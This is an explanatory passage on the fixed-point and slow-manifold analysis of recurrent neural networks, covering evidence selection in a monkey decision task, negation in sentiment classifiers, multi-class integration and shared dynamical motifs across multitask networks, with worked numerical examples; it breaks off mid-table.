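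These mechanisms differ in how soon relevant and irrelevant pulses start to have different effects. In the two-unit network, each of the following changes makes a relevant pulse count for 0.8 more than an irrelevant one:

| Mechanism | Relevant pulse | Irrelevant pulse | Difference at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (0.8, 0), c = 0.4 | (0, 0), c = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
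| Indirect input modulation | (0, 1), c = 0.4 | (0, 0), c = 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Selection vector modulation | (0, 1), c = 0.4 | (0, 1), c = 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A difference that appears immediately points to direct input modulation, while one that grows from zero could come from either of the other mechanisms, which have identical time courses here.

If selection takes time, a pulse just before the choice has little time to be selected, so the cue should change the weight of late pulses in the choice less than that of early ones. Pagan and colleagues found large differences between rats that all performed well, and the timing in a rat's brain activity matched the timing in its behaviour, as their theory predicted. They have not yet determined how much each rat relies on changed inputs and how much on changed dynamics. The answer matters for anatomy because a changed input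 could come from outside the decision-making region, whereas changed recurrent dynamics must be inside it.

The presence of irrelevant evidence in the prefrontal cortex is consistent with input modulation, because only the part of the input along s has to change. With c fixed at 0.4, a network could receive relevant evidence as (0, 1) and irrelevant evidence as (0.8, −1). Both would be easy to detect in the state, but only the relevant evidence would last.

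Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion from the monkey recordings. They fitted one linear model whose recurrent dynamics changed with the cue and another whose inputs changed slightly, and the two performed equally well. The recordings therefore don't show which mechanism the monkeys used.

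### How the choice of variables affects the answer

For an artificial network, where every weight is known, one would expect a definite answer. But the answer depends on which variables the analyst linearizes. Each unit adds up its inputs and then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The state can be written as the sums before this function or as the activities after it. Let W be the recurrent weights and D a diagonal matrix of the units' slopes at the fixed point. Apart from a term for each unit's own decay, Pagan and colleagues' two versions are:

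| Variables | Recurrent matrix | Effect of an input i |
|---|---|---|
| Sums before the nonlinearity | WD | i |
| Activities after the nonlinearity | DW | Di |

The cue acts by changing D. In the version with sums, D does not multiply the input, so the input looks the same under both cues and the analysis has to attribute all selection to the selection vector, s. Mante and colleagues used this version in 2013 and found that the selection vector changes and the input does not. Pagan and colleagues, who include Mante and Sussillo, now point out that the method guaranteed this result.

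The choice of variables affects only the explanation of how the network selects evidence, not what the network appears able to store, because WD and DW always have the same eigenvalues.

The version with activities can show both kinds of change. Pagan and colleagues applied it to networks trained in the usual way and found that these still relied mostly on selection vector modulation. The 2013 interpretation therefore held up for such networks, now with better evidence. Pagan and colleagues also built networks that used every other mixture, which shows that ordinary training finds only a small part of the possible solutions.

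A rank-one network cannot change its selection vector s with the cue. Its recurrent weights are W = αβᵀ, so all feedback passes through a single number, the dot product of β with the activities. Multiplying by D gives (Dα)βᵀ, whose left eigenvector is β whatever the cue. The cue can therefore change only how the input arrives. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, trained many rank-one networks and found that they solved the task with the same selection vector under both cues, with irrelevant evidence still plainly visible in their state. To get selection through changes in s alone, Zhang and colleagues designed a rank-three network.

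### Why an exact line is fragile

All of this assumes an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line, and almost any change in the weights moves it off that value. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other. While both are active, their activities change at the rates

dx₁/dt = 1 − x₁ − wx₂

dx₂/dt = 1 − x₂ − wx₁

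With w = 1, x₁ and x₂ stay constant wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1. These points form a line attractor with eigenvalues 0 along it and −2 across it. The difference d = x₁ − x₂ can store a number between −1 and 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives dd/dt = (w − 1)d, so a change of one percent in w has these effects:

| w | Fixed points | Where d ends up | A stored d of 0.5 after 10 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
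| 0.99 | One stable point | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | A continuous line | Where it started | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | Two stable points and a saddle | −1 or 1, unless it starts at 0 | 0.55 |

The networks have completely different fixed points and would eventually do different things with the stored number, but over 10 time units they all keep it to within about 10 percent. Comparing only their fixed points makes them seem more different as short-term memories than they are.

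Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this holds generally. Suppose a bounded line or surface of fixed points attracts the state strongly from the sides. After a small enough change to the dynamics, a line or surface of the same shape still exists close by and attracts the state. A state that starts on it stays on it, except perhaps at the edges, but may drift along it slowly, at a speed proportional to the size of the change.

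That speed also limits the error. Averaged over all stored values, the state drifts in time t by at most t times the greatest speed on the surface. In the example with w = 0.99, the greatest speed is about 0.007, so the average drift after 10 time units is at most about 0.07, on a line about 1.4 long. After 1,000 time units, the bound is longer than the line and therefore too loose to be useful.

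The theorem covers networks close to one with a perfect line attractor, but a trained network need not be close to such a network. Ságodi and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of network to remember a direction. None had a perfect continuum of fixed points, but the successful ones had a closed curve along which the state moved slowly. The state's highest speed along this curve limited the error over the 256 time steps used in training. Networks that did equally well over those steps could differ greatly over longer times, depending on their fixed points. All the networks were trained with noise, which favours strong attraction toward the curve. The saddle in Mante and colleagues' noise-free network suggests that the result may not apply to networks trained without noise.

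### A slow curve in place of the line

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for the exact fixed points in a 100-unit network trained on the monkeys' task. With the cue on and the evidence off, they found a stable fixed point near the network's starting state. One of its modes was much slower than the rest. The slow manifold is a curve that extends from the point along this slow direction, and they identify it with the line attractor of 2013. Once on the curve, the state moved slowly toward the stable point. There were also two other stable points, one for each choice, but the state did not go near them before the evidence began.

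Marraffa and colleagues then turned the evidence on and held it constant. For the evidence they analysed in most detail, the network had two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them on the curve. The choice depended on which side of the unstable point the state started. Positive evidence put the unstable point on the negative side of the starting state, which then moved to the positive choice. Negative evidence did the reverse. Changing the irrelevant evidence barely moved the unstable point. With the two streams in conflict, the researchers gradually changed one cue into the other. Halfway through, the unstable point passed the starting state and the choice switched.

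A model with one variable, the position along the curve, reproduced the 100-unit network's path with an error of about 3 percent when the evidence was on. Marraffa and colleagues found that the part of the input that points along the curve does not determine the choice. For one weak positive input, that part pointed toward the wrong answer, but the network still chose correctly. This agrees with the 2013 pulse experiment, in which the first push along the line did not predict the final movement.

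The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because they freeze the evidence at different values. Let p be the position along the curve and f(p) the small drift at that position without evidence. Then, approximately,

p(t+1) = p(t) + f(p(t)) + s · i(t)

On a perfect line, f is zero everywhere and p is an exact sum of the evidence. In Marraffa and colleagues' network, f is zero at three stable points, one in the middle and one on either side. If all three lie on one curve, there must also be an unstable point between each neighbouring pair. Constant positive evidence adds the same amount to the drift everywhere. If the evidence is strong enough, the middle point merges with the unstable point on its positive side and both vanish. Two stable points remain, separated by an unstable point on the negative side of the start.

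This simple sum predicts that one pair of fixed points appears and one pair vanishes as the relevant evidence goes from negative to positive. Marraffa and colleagues found two appearances and two disappearances, all at evidence between about −0.015 and 0.020. That range includes the weakest evidence used in training, ±0.009, so a single unstable boundary may be too simple a description of the hardest trials. A slow curve still persisted across the whole range.

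Holding the evidence constant also leaves out much of the task's difficulty. In real trials the samples are noisy, and a run of misleading ones could carry the state across the boundary. The fixed points under constant evidence show where the state is heading, and the sum describes how the samples combine on the way there.

The accounts do differ on what happens if the evidence stops halfway through a trial. A perfect line would hold the partial total indefinitely. On Marraffa and colleagues' curve, a small total would drift back to zero and a large one would drift on to a finished choice. The wide gap between the slow mode and the others shows that the state reaches the curve quickly, but not how long a total lasts there. Stopping the evidence at different times and measuring how far the total drifts within a trial would show whether the difference matters in practice.

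Much of the line-attractor account still holds when the points along the line are slow rather than exactly fixed. The network's state still changes slowly along one direction and decays quickly toward the line from the others, so its position along the line can represent a total for a limited time. The selection vector is still the left eigenvector of the slow mode. It depends mainly on how the fast modes decay, which is what linearizing around a slow point describes most reliably.

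In this network, the state can rest only at certain points along the line. The outer stable points represent a finished choice, and the middle one represents no evidence. A partial total exists only while the state moves slowly between these points, so the network stores it in a slow transient, as the averaging network did with its two numbers.

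## Adding up sentiment and handling "not"

In the monkeys' task, the cue stayed on while the evidence arrived, so the network did not have to store which stream was relevant. But a network that reads a review one word at a time no longer has "not" in its input when it reaches "good" in "not good", so it has to store the negation briefly. It also has to store its overall estimate of the sentiment until the review ends, perhaps hundreds of words later.

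In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to label reviews as positive or negative. They used 500,000 reviews from Yelp, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On each dataset they trained a plain recurrent network and three gated ones, then analysed the best-performing network of each type.

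A network can do most of sentiment classification by storing one number, a running total of word scores. A bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word a fixed score and adds up the scores regardless of order, reached 93.4 percent accuracy on Yelp, compared with 95.1 to 95.8 percent for the three gated networks. On IMDB it beat all four recurrent networks. A network that does better than the bag of words must be using something besides a running total.

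### One total for a whole review

Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero and found about 500 slow points in each network, spread along a curve. The curve runs in the same direction as the output weights, so the state's position on it determines the predicted sentiment. When they started a network from states it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

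In the network they describe most fully, a gated network called an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words. The next two had time constants of about 100 words, and the rest were faster. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, the slowest mode retains 84 percent of a disturbance and the next two each retain about 17 percent, so information from the opening words reaches the end mainly through the slowest mode.

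To see how a word moves the state, the researchers used the input Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the next state. Multiplying it by a word's input vector gives the word's immediate effect. Projecting that effect onto the slowest mode's left eigenvector, the selection vector of the previous section, gives the part that lasts. Positive words had lasting effects in one direction along the curve, negative words had lasting effects in the other direction, and neutral words had almost none. This held all along the curve, so "great" adds about the same amount whether the review has been kind or harsh so far.

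The linearized network predicted the next state with an error of about 10 percent of the state's length, but one word may move the state only a short distance, so the error could be large by comparison. The linearized LSTM classified whole reviews much less accurately than the real one, presumably because such errors accumulate. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM, so the linearized network's lower accuracy came from the approximation rather than from the strategy of adding.

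Smith and colleagues later reduced such errors by training a network together with its linear approximation and another network that learned where to linearize at each step. The approximation could then run through whole trials. They showed this on the three-bit memory and on the choice between two streams of evidence, but not on reviews. The extra training also changes the network being studied.

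The curve of slow points appeared in almost every combination of network and dataset. The plain network trained on Yelp instead had an unstable oscillation and scored slightly below the bag-of-words model.

### Words that change other words

A single linear model cannot handle "not bad" because it subtracts the same amount for "bad" whatever comes before it. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues could only speculate about how the gated networks did better.

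Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the mechanism in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. When they shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, a gated network's accuracy fell by about 4 percent, to roughly that of a bag-of-words model. The plain network's accuracy barely changed, because it had made little use of word order.

They first studied a toy language in which they knew what each word should do. Its ordinary words had scores from −2 to 2. "Extremely" doubled the score of the next word, and "not" reversed the signs of the next four words' scores. The network read 50 words in random order and had to output the running total after each one. For example, "not the the good" should lower the total by 1.

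The trained network again had a line of slow points, and ordinary words moved its state along the line. "Extremely" and "not" moved the state off the line, where the same input has a different effect. "Good" adds 1 when the state is on the line, adds 2 after "extremely", and subtracts 1 after "not". The weights stay the same, but the input Jacobian depends on the state. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", which matches how long each word was supposed to act.

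The modes near the line matched these durations. A mode that decayed very fast lined up with the displacement caused by "extremely", and a pair of modes that rotate as they decay lined up with the displacement caused by "not". To test whether the network used these modes, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo deleted the part of the displacement along them before the word "bad" arrived. Deleting the part along the fast mode abolished the doubling, and deleting the part along the rotating pair abolished the reversal, even with neutral words between "not" and "bad".

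Modifiers aren't labeled in real reviews, so the researchers took the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp reviews and measured how much each one changed the input Jacobian for the next word. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as "zero" and "five", which make sense as modifiers before "stars".

Two directions accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the state's displacement from the line after these words. Within the plane of these directions, words like "not" pushed the state to one side and words like "extremely" pushed it to the other. The displacement decayed with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. Five words later, 15 percent remained in the first direction and 31 percent in the second. After ten words, 2 and 10 percent remained. These movements do not appear in the usual plot of a network's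 activity, which shows only the two directions in which the state varies most.

The strongest evidence that the network needs these directions comes from removing them. At every step, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo deleted the part of the state in the top three modifier directions. In their test sentences, "not" and "extremely" lost their effect, but the other words added up as before. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by about as much as it did when they shuffled the words. Deleting three random directions made almost no difference.

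They also tested whether the mechanism was enough to explain the recurrent networks' advantage over a bag-of-words classifier. They gave the classifier 400 modifier words, each of which temporarily changed the scores of later words, and let it weight the beginning and end of a review differently. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.6 to 95.6 percent, closing about 90 percent of the gap with the best recurrent network, which reached 95.8 percent.

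The special treatment of beginnings and endings also came from the recurrent network. The network starts each review with its state displaced in the modifier directions, much as if it had just read "extremely", so the first words count for more. A word's effect on the output starts out large and shrinks over about 50 words, mainly through two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 words. The last words also count for more because the review ends before their effects can shrink. Both position effects are small. Removing the first reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68, and removing the second reduced it by 20.

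### One sentence, word by word

A model with two numbers shows how a lasting total and a temporary modifier work together. All its scores are invented, but it has the same form as an approximation that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted to their network. Let p be the running total and n the strength of the negation. The word "not" sets n to 1, and each later word multiplies n by 0.7, which gives a time constant of 2.8 words. A word changes the total by

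a + n × b

where a is its ordinary score and b is the change that a full-strength "not" makes to that score. "Good" has a = 1 and b = −2, "lovely" has a = 2 and b = −3, and all other words have zero for both. The sentence is "Not good but the staff were lovely".

| Word | n when the word arrives | Change in the total | Total p | n afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| good | 1.00 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1.00 | 0.70 |
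| but | 0.70 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.49 |
| the | 0.49 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.34 |
| staff | 0.34 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.24 |
| were | 0.24 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.17 |
| lovely | 0.17 | 2 − 0.50 = 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The sentiment total stays the same through four neutral words while the negation fades. Some negation remains when the network reads "lovely", so the word adds half a point less than it should, even though "not" doesn't apply to it. A memory that fades at a fixed rate can only approximate where a negation grammatically ends.

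If n is reset to zero after the first word, the final total is 3, because the model still adds but has lost the negation. If p is reset to zero after "but", the final total is 1.50, because the reset erases the complaint about the food.

The total fits the rule about attractors and transients, since the state stores it along a line of slow points. The modifier fits too, since it is a transient that transforms the words that follow. But when "good" arrives, n is the only trace of "not" in the model, so n also stores information, and the transformation depends on that storage.

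Deleting the modifier directions from the trained network therefore cannot show which of the two functions they serve, because it removes both at once. In the small model, separate numbers control them. The factor 0.7 sets how long the negation lasts, and b sets how it affects a word. Raising the factor to 0.9 leaves "not good" at −1 but lowers the final total to −0.77, making the whole sentence negative. A similar experiment on a trained network would slow the decay of the displacement without changing how the network responds to a word at any given displacement.

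In these networks, the slow direction holds the total that the output depends on, while the fast directions hold, for a few words, information about how to count what comes next. A network with direct access to earlier words would not need this fading memory. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with such access, also has a direction in its middle layers that roughly separates negated prompts from plain ones. However, that direction need not preserve "not" from one word to the next.

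### More than two classes

With more classes, a network may have to keep more than one total. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained gated networks to sort news articles and encyclopedia entries by topic, predict star ratings and tag comments with emotions.

To classify text into three topics, a network needs to track only two differences between the topics' evidence totals. It only has to pick the topic with the most evidence, and totals of 5, 3 and 2 give the same answer as 7, 5 and 4. Consistent with this, Aitken and colleagues found a flat, roughly triangular region of slow points with one corner for each topic. At each point, two modes lasted about as long as an article, and the rest decayed within a few words. In general, N exclusive classes need N − 1 numbers, a pattern that held for up to ten classes in artificial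 data.

| Task | What the network has to keep | Shape of the slow region |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | One balance | Line |
| Three topics | Two differences | Triangle |
| Four topics | Three differences | Tetrahedron |
| One to five stars | Sentiment and intensity | Part of a plane |
| Two independent labels | Two separate totals | Square |

For star ratings from one to five, the networks used two dimensions, roughly for how favourable a word is and how strong it is, even though a single line could represent all five ratings. With two dimensions, "okay" counts as evidence for three stars, whereas on a single line it would not count as evidence for any rating. The two dimensions could be predicted from simple word counts. Aitken and colleagues tabulated how often each word appeared in reviews with each rating, and two dimensions captured over 95 percent of the variation in the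 table. The shape of the memory therefore depends on the statistics of the training text as well as on the number of possible answers.

It also depends on how strongly training penalizes large weights. As Aitken and colleagues strengthened this penalty in the star-rating networks, the effects of word order disappeared first. Then the plane of slow points shrank to a line, and finally no mode lasted as long as a review. Accuracy dropped sharply at each collapse, but even the networks without a long-lasting mode did better than chance, and the researchers could not explain how. These networks may have judged a review by its last few words, which would need only short-lived storage.

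Aitken and colleagues could not tell whether any of their slow points were exactly fixed. In a network that classified news articles into three topics, the state would drift by less than 0.1 from any point in the triangle over the length of an average article, and it moved most slowly near the corners.

### Seven intents with fewer than seven attractors

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small networks to sort voice assistant requests, which are much shorter than reviews, into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The rule for exclusive classes predicts a continuous, six-dimensional slow region. The networks often used fewer dimensions without losing accuracy, and a search from more than 25,000 states found only a few separate fixed points.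 One gated network with 16 units had three attractors and four saddles.

That network's states at the end of a request nevertheless formed seven distinct groups, one for each intent. Because there are only three attractors, at least four intents have none of their own. The network must tell some intents apart by where the state is when the request ends. Without further input, states from different groups would eventually converge to the same attractor.

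This resembles the averaging network, which also kept its numbers only because it answered before the state had settled. How long the intents would last depends on how fast the state moves at the seven groups, which the list of fixed points does not show. One could measure that duration directly by feeding the network blank inputs after each request and checking when its answers begin to fail.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), by the same researchers, studied questions about air travel, almost three quarters of which had the same intent, asking about flights. A gated network with 64 units classified 93.7 percent of test questions correctly, but most rare intents ended up in one crowded region of its state space. The final states for questions about flight numbers formed a reasonably distinct group, yet the network labelled only two of the eight test questions correctly,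 because its output weights were poorly aligned with that group. A decoder trained on the states alone could therefore overestimate how well the network classified these questions. The states for questions about aircraft overlapped with those of other intents, but the output weights pointed at the middle of the group and the network labelled six of nine correctly.

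## Fifteen tasks in one network

Each network described so far learned one task, so its fixed points could have been specific to that task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on up to 15 tasks at once to see whether tasks that need the same operation use the same fixed points. They use the term "dynamical motif" for reusable dynamics around a set of fixed points that perform one computation under a given input.

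They adapted the tasks from an earlier set of 20 by Yang and colleagues. In each trial the network receives one or two stimuli, each with a strength and an angle on a circle, through either of two channels called modalities. It must answer with a direction, much as the monkeys answered by looking at a target.

| Tasks | Correct response | What the network has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| DelayPro, DelayAnti | On a go signal, toward the stimulus or opposite to it, while the stimulus stays on | Nothing |
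| MemoryPro, MemoryAnti | The same, but the stimulus ends before a delay | One angle |
| ReactPro, ReactAnti | At once, toward the stimulus or opposite to it | Nothing |
| Five integration tasks | Toward the stronger of two successive stimuli | The first angle and its strength, then the chosen angle |
| ReactMatch2Sample, ReactNonMatch2Sample | At once toward the second stimulus, if its angle equals the first or is opposite to it | One angle |
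| ReactCategoryPro, ReactCategoryAnti | At once toward the second stimulus, if both lie in the same half of the circle or in different halves | One bit |

The network's update is

h(t+1) = 0.8 h(t) + 0.2 σ(W h(t) + W_in u(t) + b + noise)

where W holds the recurrent weights, W_in the input weights and b a constant for each unit. The function σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), called softplus, is smooth and never negative. Of the 20 inputs, one tells the network to hold still or respond, four describe the stimuli, and 15 indicate the task. The task input, or rule, stays on throughout the trial, so the network does not have to remember which task it is doing. The three outputs give the cosine and sine of the response direction and show whether the network is still holding still.

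Apart from noise, the inputs change only when a new period of the trial begins. Each period is therefore a frozen-input system with its own fixed points, and the network actually receives that constant input for hundreds of milliseconds. The sentiment networks, by contrast, received a new word at every step.

The equation also shows what a rule can do. With D as the diagonal matrix of the units' slopes, the Jacobian is

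J = 0.8 I + 0.2 D W

A constant rule input changes D but not W, as the cue did in the network trained on the monkeys' task. The slope of softplus is 0.02 at an input of −4, 0.5 at 0 and 0.98 at 4, so a strongly negative rule input almost disconnects a unit from the rest of the network. Without feedback, such a unit loses 20 percent of its activity per step, a time constant of 4.5 steps. A lasting memory needs a mode of DW with an eigenvalue of 1, so that feedback exactly replaces the activity that leaks away.

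### An angle from stimulus to response

Driscoll and colleagues first trained a 256-unit network on MemoryPro alone. During the opening context period, when the rule input is on and there is no stimulus, the fixed points form a ring with one more point at its centre, and the network's state moves to that central point.

When the stimulus appears, the input changes, and so do the fixed points. Each stimulus angle has its own fixed point, and the state moves from the centre toward the one for the current angle. These points are spread out in directions that the output weights ignore, so the network can represent the angle without responding prematurely. Three outputs read from 256 units, so at least 253 directions have no effect on the output.

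When the stimulus ends, the inputs return to exactly their values in the context period, so the network has the same fixed points as it did then. But the stimulus has moved the state well away from the centre, in a direction that depends on the angle, and the state now settles on the nearby part of the ring. Its position along the ring stores the angle through the delay, which lasts between 200 and 1,600 milliseconds.

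The fixed points and their eigenvalues are identical in the context and memory periods, even though during the context period the network has yet to receive the information it stores during the memory period. The two periods differ in where the network's state starts, so an analyst needs the trajectories as well as the fixed points to tell which computation the network is performing.

At the response, the input that tells the network to hold still falls to zero. The ring is now tilted so that positions along it affect the output. A model with four coordinates shows what the tilt does. Suppose the output weights read only the last two coordinates, and the ring's point for angle θ is

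(cos β cos θ, cos β sin θ, sin β cos θ, sin β sin θ)

where β is the tilt. At β = 0 the outputs are zero whatever the angle. At 30 degrees they are half of cos θ and sin θ, and at 90 degrees they are exactly cos θ and sin θ. The tilt turns a silent memory into an action without moving any angle relative to the others.

### How much of the ring is fixed

On a true ring attractor, every angle would be equally stable. Marraffa and colleagues, who had found a slow curve instead of a line attractor in the choice network, reanalysed the 256-unit network with the inputs of the context and memory periods. They found an attracting two-dimensional surface containing a closed loop with only two fixed points, one stable and one a saddle. The rest of the loop consists of two slow paths from the saddle to the stable point, one on each side, so nearly every stored angle would eventually drift to the same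 value.

To get a rough idea of how much this matters, suppose the stored angle φ changes at a rate of −0.002 sin φ radians per step. This makes 0 degrees stable and 180 degrees a saddle.

| Stored angle | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8.2° | 1.4° |
| 90° | 78.6° | 15.4° |
| 170° | 167.8° | 114.2° |

Driscoll and colleagues count a response as correct if it is within 18 degrees of the target. By that standard, this loop is a good memory for 100 steps, over which no angle drifts by more than about 11.4 degrees, but a poor one for 1,000 steps.

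The two descriptions of the ring need not conflict. On a loop of radius 1, the state in this model moves by at most 0.002 per step, so q is never above 2 × 10⁻⁶. Driscoll and colleagues accepted points with q anywhere from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³, depending on the case. At a threshold of 10⁻³, the whole loop would count as a ring of fixed points.

Marraffa and colleagues argue that one should expect such a loop, because an exact ring is as fragile as an exact line attractor.

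The reanalysis also casts doubt on whether the central fixed point is stable. Marraffa and colleagues found a third fixed point, which repels the state in two directions. An attracting loop on a surface like this must surround at least one fixed point, and this is the only candidate. If the network waits for the stimulus at this point, the state leaves slowly rather than being held there. Driscoll and colleagues, by contrast, describe the central point as stable in a network trained on two tasks.

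### Following fixed points from one input to another

To decide whether two periods or two tasks use the same motif, Driscoll and colleagues gradually turn one input into the other:

u(α) = (1 − α) u₁ + α u₂

They raise α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and search for fixed points at each step. When α interpolates between two rules, α = 0.5 means that both rule inputs are half on, which never happens in training. If the fixed point of interest moves smoothly as α goes from 0 to 1 and keeps its stability, they count it as a single, reused fixed point.

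Calculus gives some support for this criterion. If the input changes by a small amount du, a fixed point moves by

dh\* = (I − J)⁻¹ B du

where B is the input Jacobian. The inverse exists unless J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. A fixed point can therefore be followed until one of its eigenvalues reaches 1, where it may merge with another fixed point and vanish. Such a qualitative change is a bifurcation. On a ring there is always an eigenvalue close to 1, so a small change of input can slide individual points a long way round, and it is the ring as a whole that one has to follow.

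The single unit from the three-bit section, with update tanh(2h + u), gives an example of a break. It has one fixed point near 1 at a constant input of 1.5, and one near −1 at an input of −1.5. As α increases in steps of 0.05, moving the input from 1.5 to −1.5, the upper fixed point has fallen only to 0.85 at α = 0.65. At α = 0.70 it no longer exists, and the state settles near −0.99. By the criterion, the fixed points at the two inputs are different.

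But suppose the unit's feedback strength were lowered from 2 to 0.5 along the way. The unit would then have only one fixed point at any input, and that point would move smoothly from positive to negative as the input changed. Raising the feedback to 2 again would complete an unbroken path between the same two end points. An unbroken path supports the claim that two motifs are shared, but a break on one path cannot rule out an unbroken path elsewhere, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can check every path.

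In the MemoryPro network, a ring was present at every step between the memory and response inputs. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that the same ring is used for both memory and response, and rotates in between. This may not hold in every network. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) made the same comparison in a network trained on all 15 tasks and found a ring-like family of points under the memory input, but only a single stable point under the response input. In that network the remembered angle would disappear if the response period went on long enough, so a correct answer has to come from the transient activity before the network settles.

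### Which tasks share

In a network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the state followed different paths in the two tasks while the stimulus was on. Each intermediate rule produced two stable points with an unstable point between them. The state moved away from the unstable point and ended at a different stable point in each task. Both tasks then used the same ring, and the state's position on it depended on the direction of the response.

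A stimulus at 30 degrees in MemoryAnti therefore leads to the same part of the ring as a stimulus at 210 degrees in MemoryPro. Comparing the two tasks shows that the network reverses the angle before the delay and stores the answer. A decoder trained only on MemoryAnti trials could recover the stimulus angle from the ring and give the impression that the network stores the stimulus, because the stimulus and answer always differ by 180 degrees in that task.

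A network trained on 15 tasks may have hundreds of fixed points under one input, most of them irrelevant to the task period being studied. Driscoll and colleagues usually followed the fixed point closest to the network's state at the end of the period. For the two category tasks, they instead followed the closest unstable point because it seemed to matter more for the decision, though the closest stable point was also shared.

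Both category tasks divide the circle at 180 degrees, so stimuli at 170 and 190 degrees belong to different categories, while those at 10 and 170 degrees belong to the same one. The unstable point near this boundary pushes the state to one side or the other. As one category rule turned into the other, the point moved continuously and stayed unstable. During the delay after the stimulus, both tasks use the same two point attractors, so the network keeps one bit, the category, and discards the exact angle.

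The meaning of the bit is less clear. Driscoll and colleagues describe it as the category to which the network must respond, which in ReactCategoryAnti is the opposite of the first stimulus's category. But they also found that the same first stimulus moves the state in much the same way in both tasks, which would fit a memory of the stimulus's own category. Checking whether the same stimulus leads to the same attractor under both rules would show which category the bit represents.

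DelayAnti and ReactPro are the paper's example of two tasks that do not share a dynamical motif. By the end of the context period, the network's state is in different places in the two tasks, and once the stimulus appears, it moves in mostly different directions. As the rule input changed from one task's to the other's, the relevant fixed point jumped and its largest eigenvalue crossed 1. DelayAnti requires a response in the direction opposite the stimulus after a delay, while ReactPro requires an immediate response in the same direction. The comparison shows that networks do not share every motif across tasks, but it does not show which of these two differences is responsible.

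Across all pairs of tasks, the degree of sharing varied continuously. The closer together two tasks placed the network's state before the stimulus, the more similarly the state first moved afterwards.

### Groups of units and what happens without them

Following fixed points compares only one pair of tasks at a time. To get an overview, Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in every period of every task. They then grouped units that varied in the same periods, and periods that involved the same units. Periods with similar demands ended up in the same group. For example, the network used different units to respond from memory than to respond to a stimulus that had just appeared.

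They trained three networks at each of 48 settings, which differed in properties such as architecture, activation function, starting weights and size. The trained networks grouped the task periods in similar ways and resembled one another more than they resembled untrained networks. The grouping therefore comes from learning the tasks, not just from the pattern of inputs.

Each group of periods was tied to its own units in networks whose units cannot be negative, but not in networks of tanh units. The difference arises because two motifs interfere least when their activity patterns are at right angles. With negative values allowed, patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both use both units. If all values are zero or positive, two patterns can be at right angles only if no unit is active in both, so keeping motifs fully apart requires separate groups of units.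 A tanh network can keep motifs equally separate along directions that mix all the units, and removing a group of units would then not isolate a motif.

Driscoll and colleagues removed groups from a 128-unit softplus network by setting their outputs to zero for the whole trial. They tested six such lesions:

| Group removed | A task it disrupted | A task or period it left largely intact |
|---|---|---|
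| Delayed response | MemoryPro, response period | MemoryPro, stimulus period |
| Reversal of the stimulus | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Modality 1 | IntegrationModality1 | IntegrationModality2 |
| Modality 2 | IntegrationModality2 | IntegrationModality1 |
| Category memory | ReactCategoryPro | IntegrationModality1 |
| Memory of an angle | IntegrationModality1 | ReactCategoryPro |

The last two rows are strong evidence together because each memory fails without its own units but survives without the other's. General damage to the network cannot explain this pattern. It separates two kinds of storage from each other, but does not separate storage from transformation.

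The delayed-response lesion comes closer to that. It left the stimulus period's fixed points almost where they were, but in the response period the ring hardly rotated into the directions that drive the output. This suggests that the network still stored the angle but could no longer use it to produce a response. Decoding the angle at the end of the delay in the damaged network would test this. So would removing the units only during the response, since a lesion that lasts the whole trial could also have harmed the memory. Driscoll and colleagues note that the borders between groups depend on an arbitrary threshold, and for the two memory lesions they had to remove two neighbouring groups together.

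### Learning a task with one new input vector

If a network already has all the motifs that a new task needs, it should be able to learn the task by learning when to use them. Driscoll and colleagues trained 256-unit networks on other tasks, then trained only the 256 input weights for a new rule, MemoryAnti, and kept all the other weights frozen. The trained weights are about 0.4 percent of the network's 71,683 parameters. As the equation shows, they add one constant vector inside σ.

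They compared four kinds of preparation, with five networks each:

| Earlier training | What it provides | Learning of MemoryAnti |
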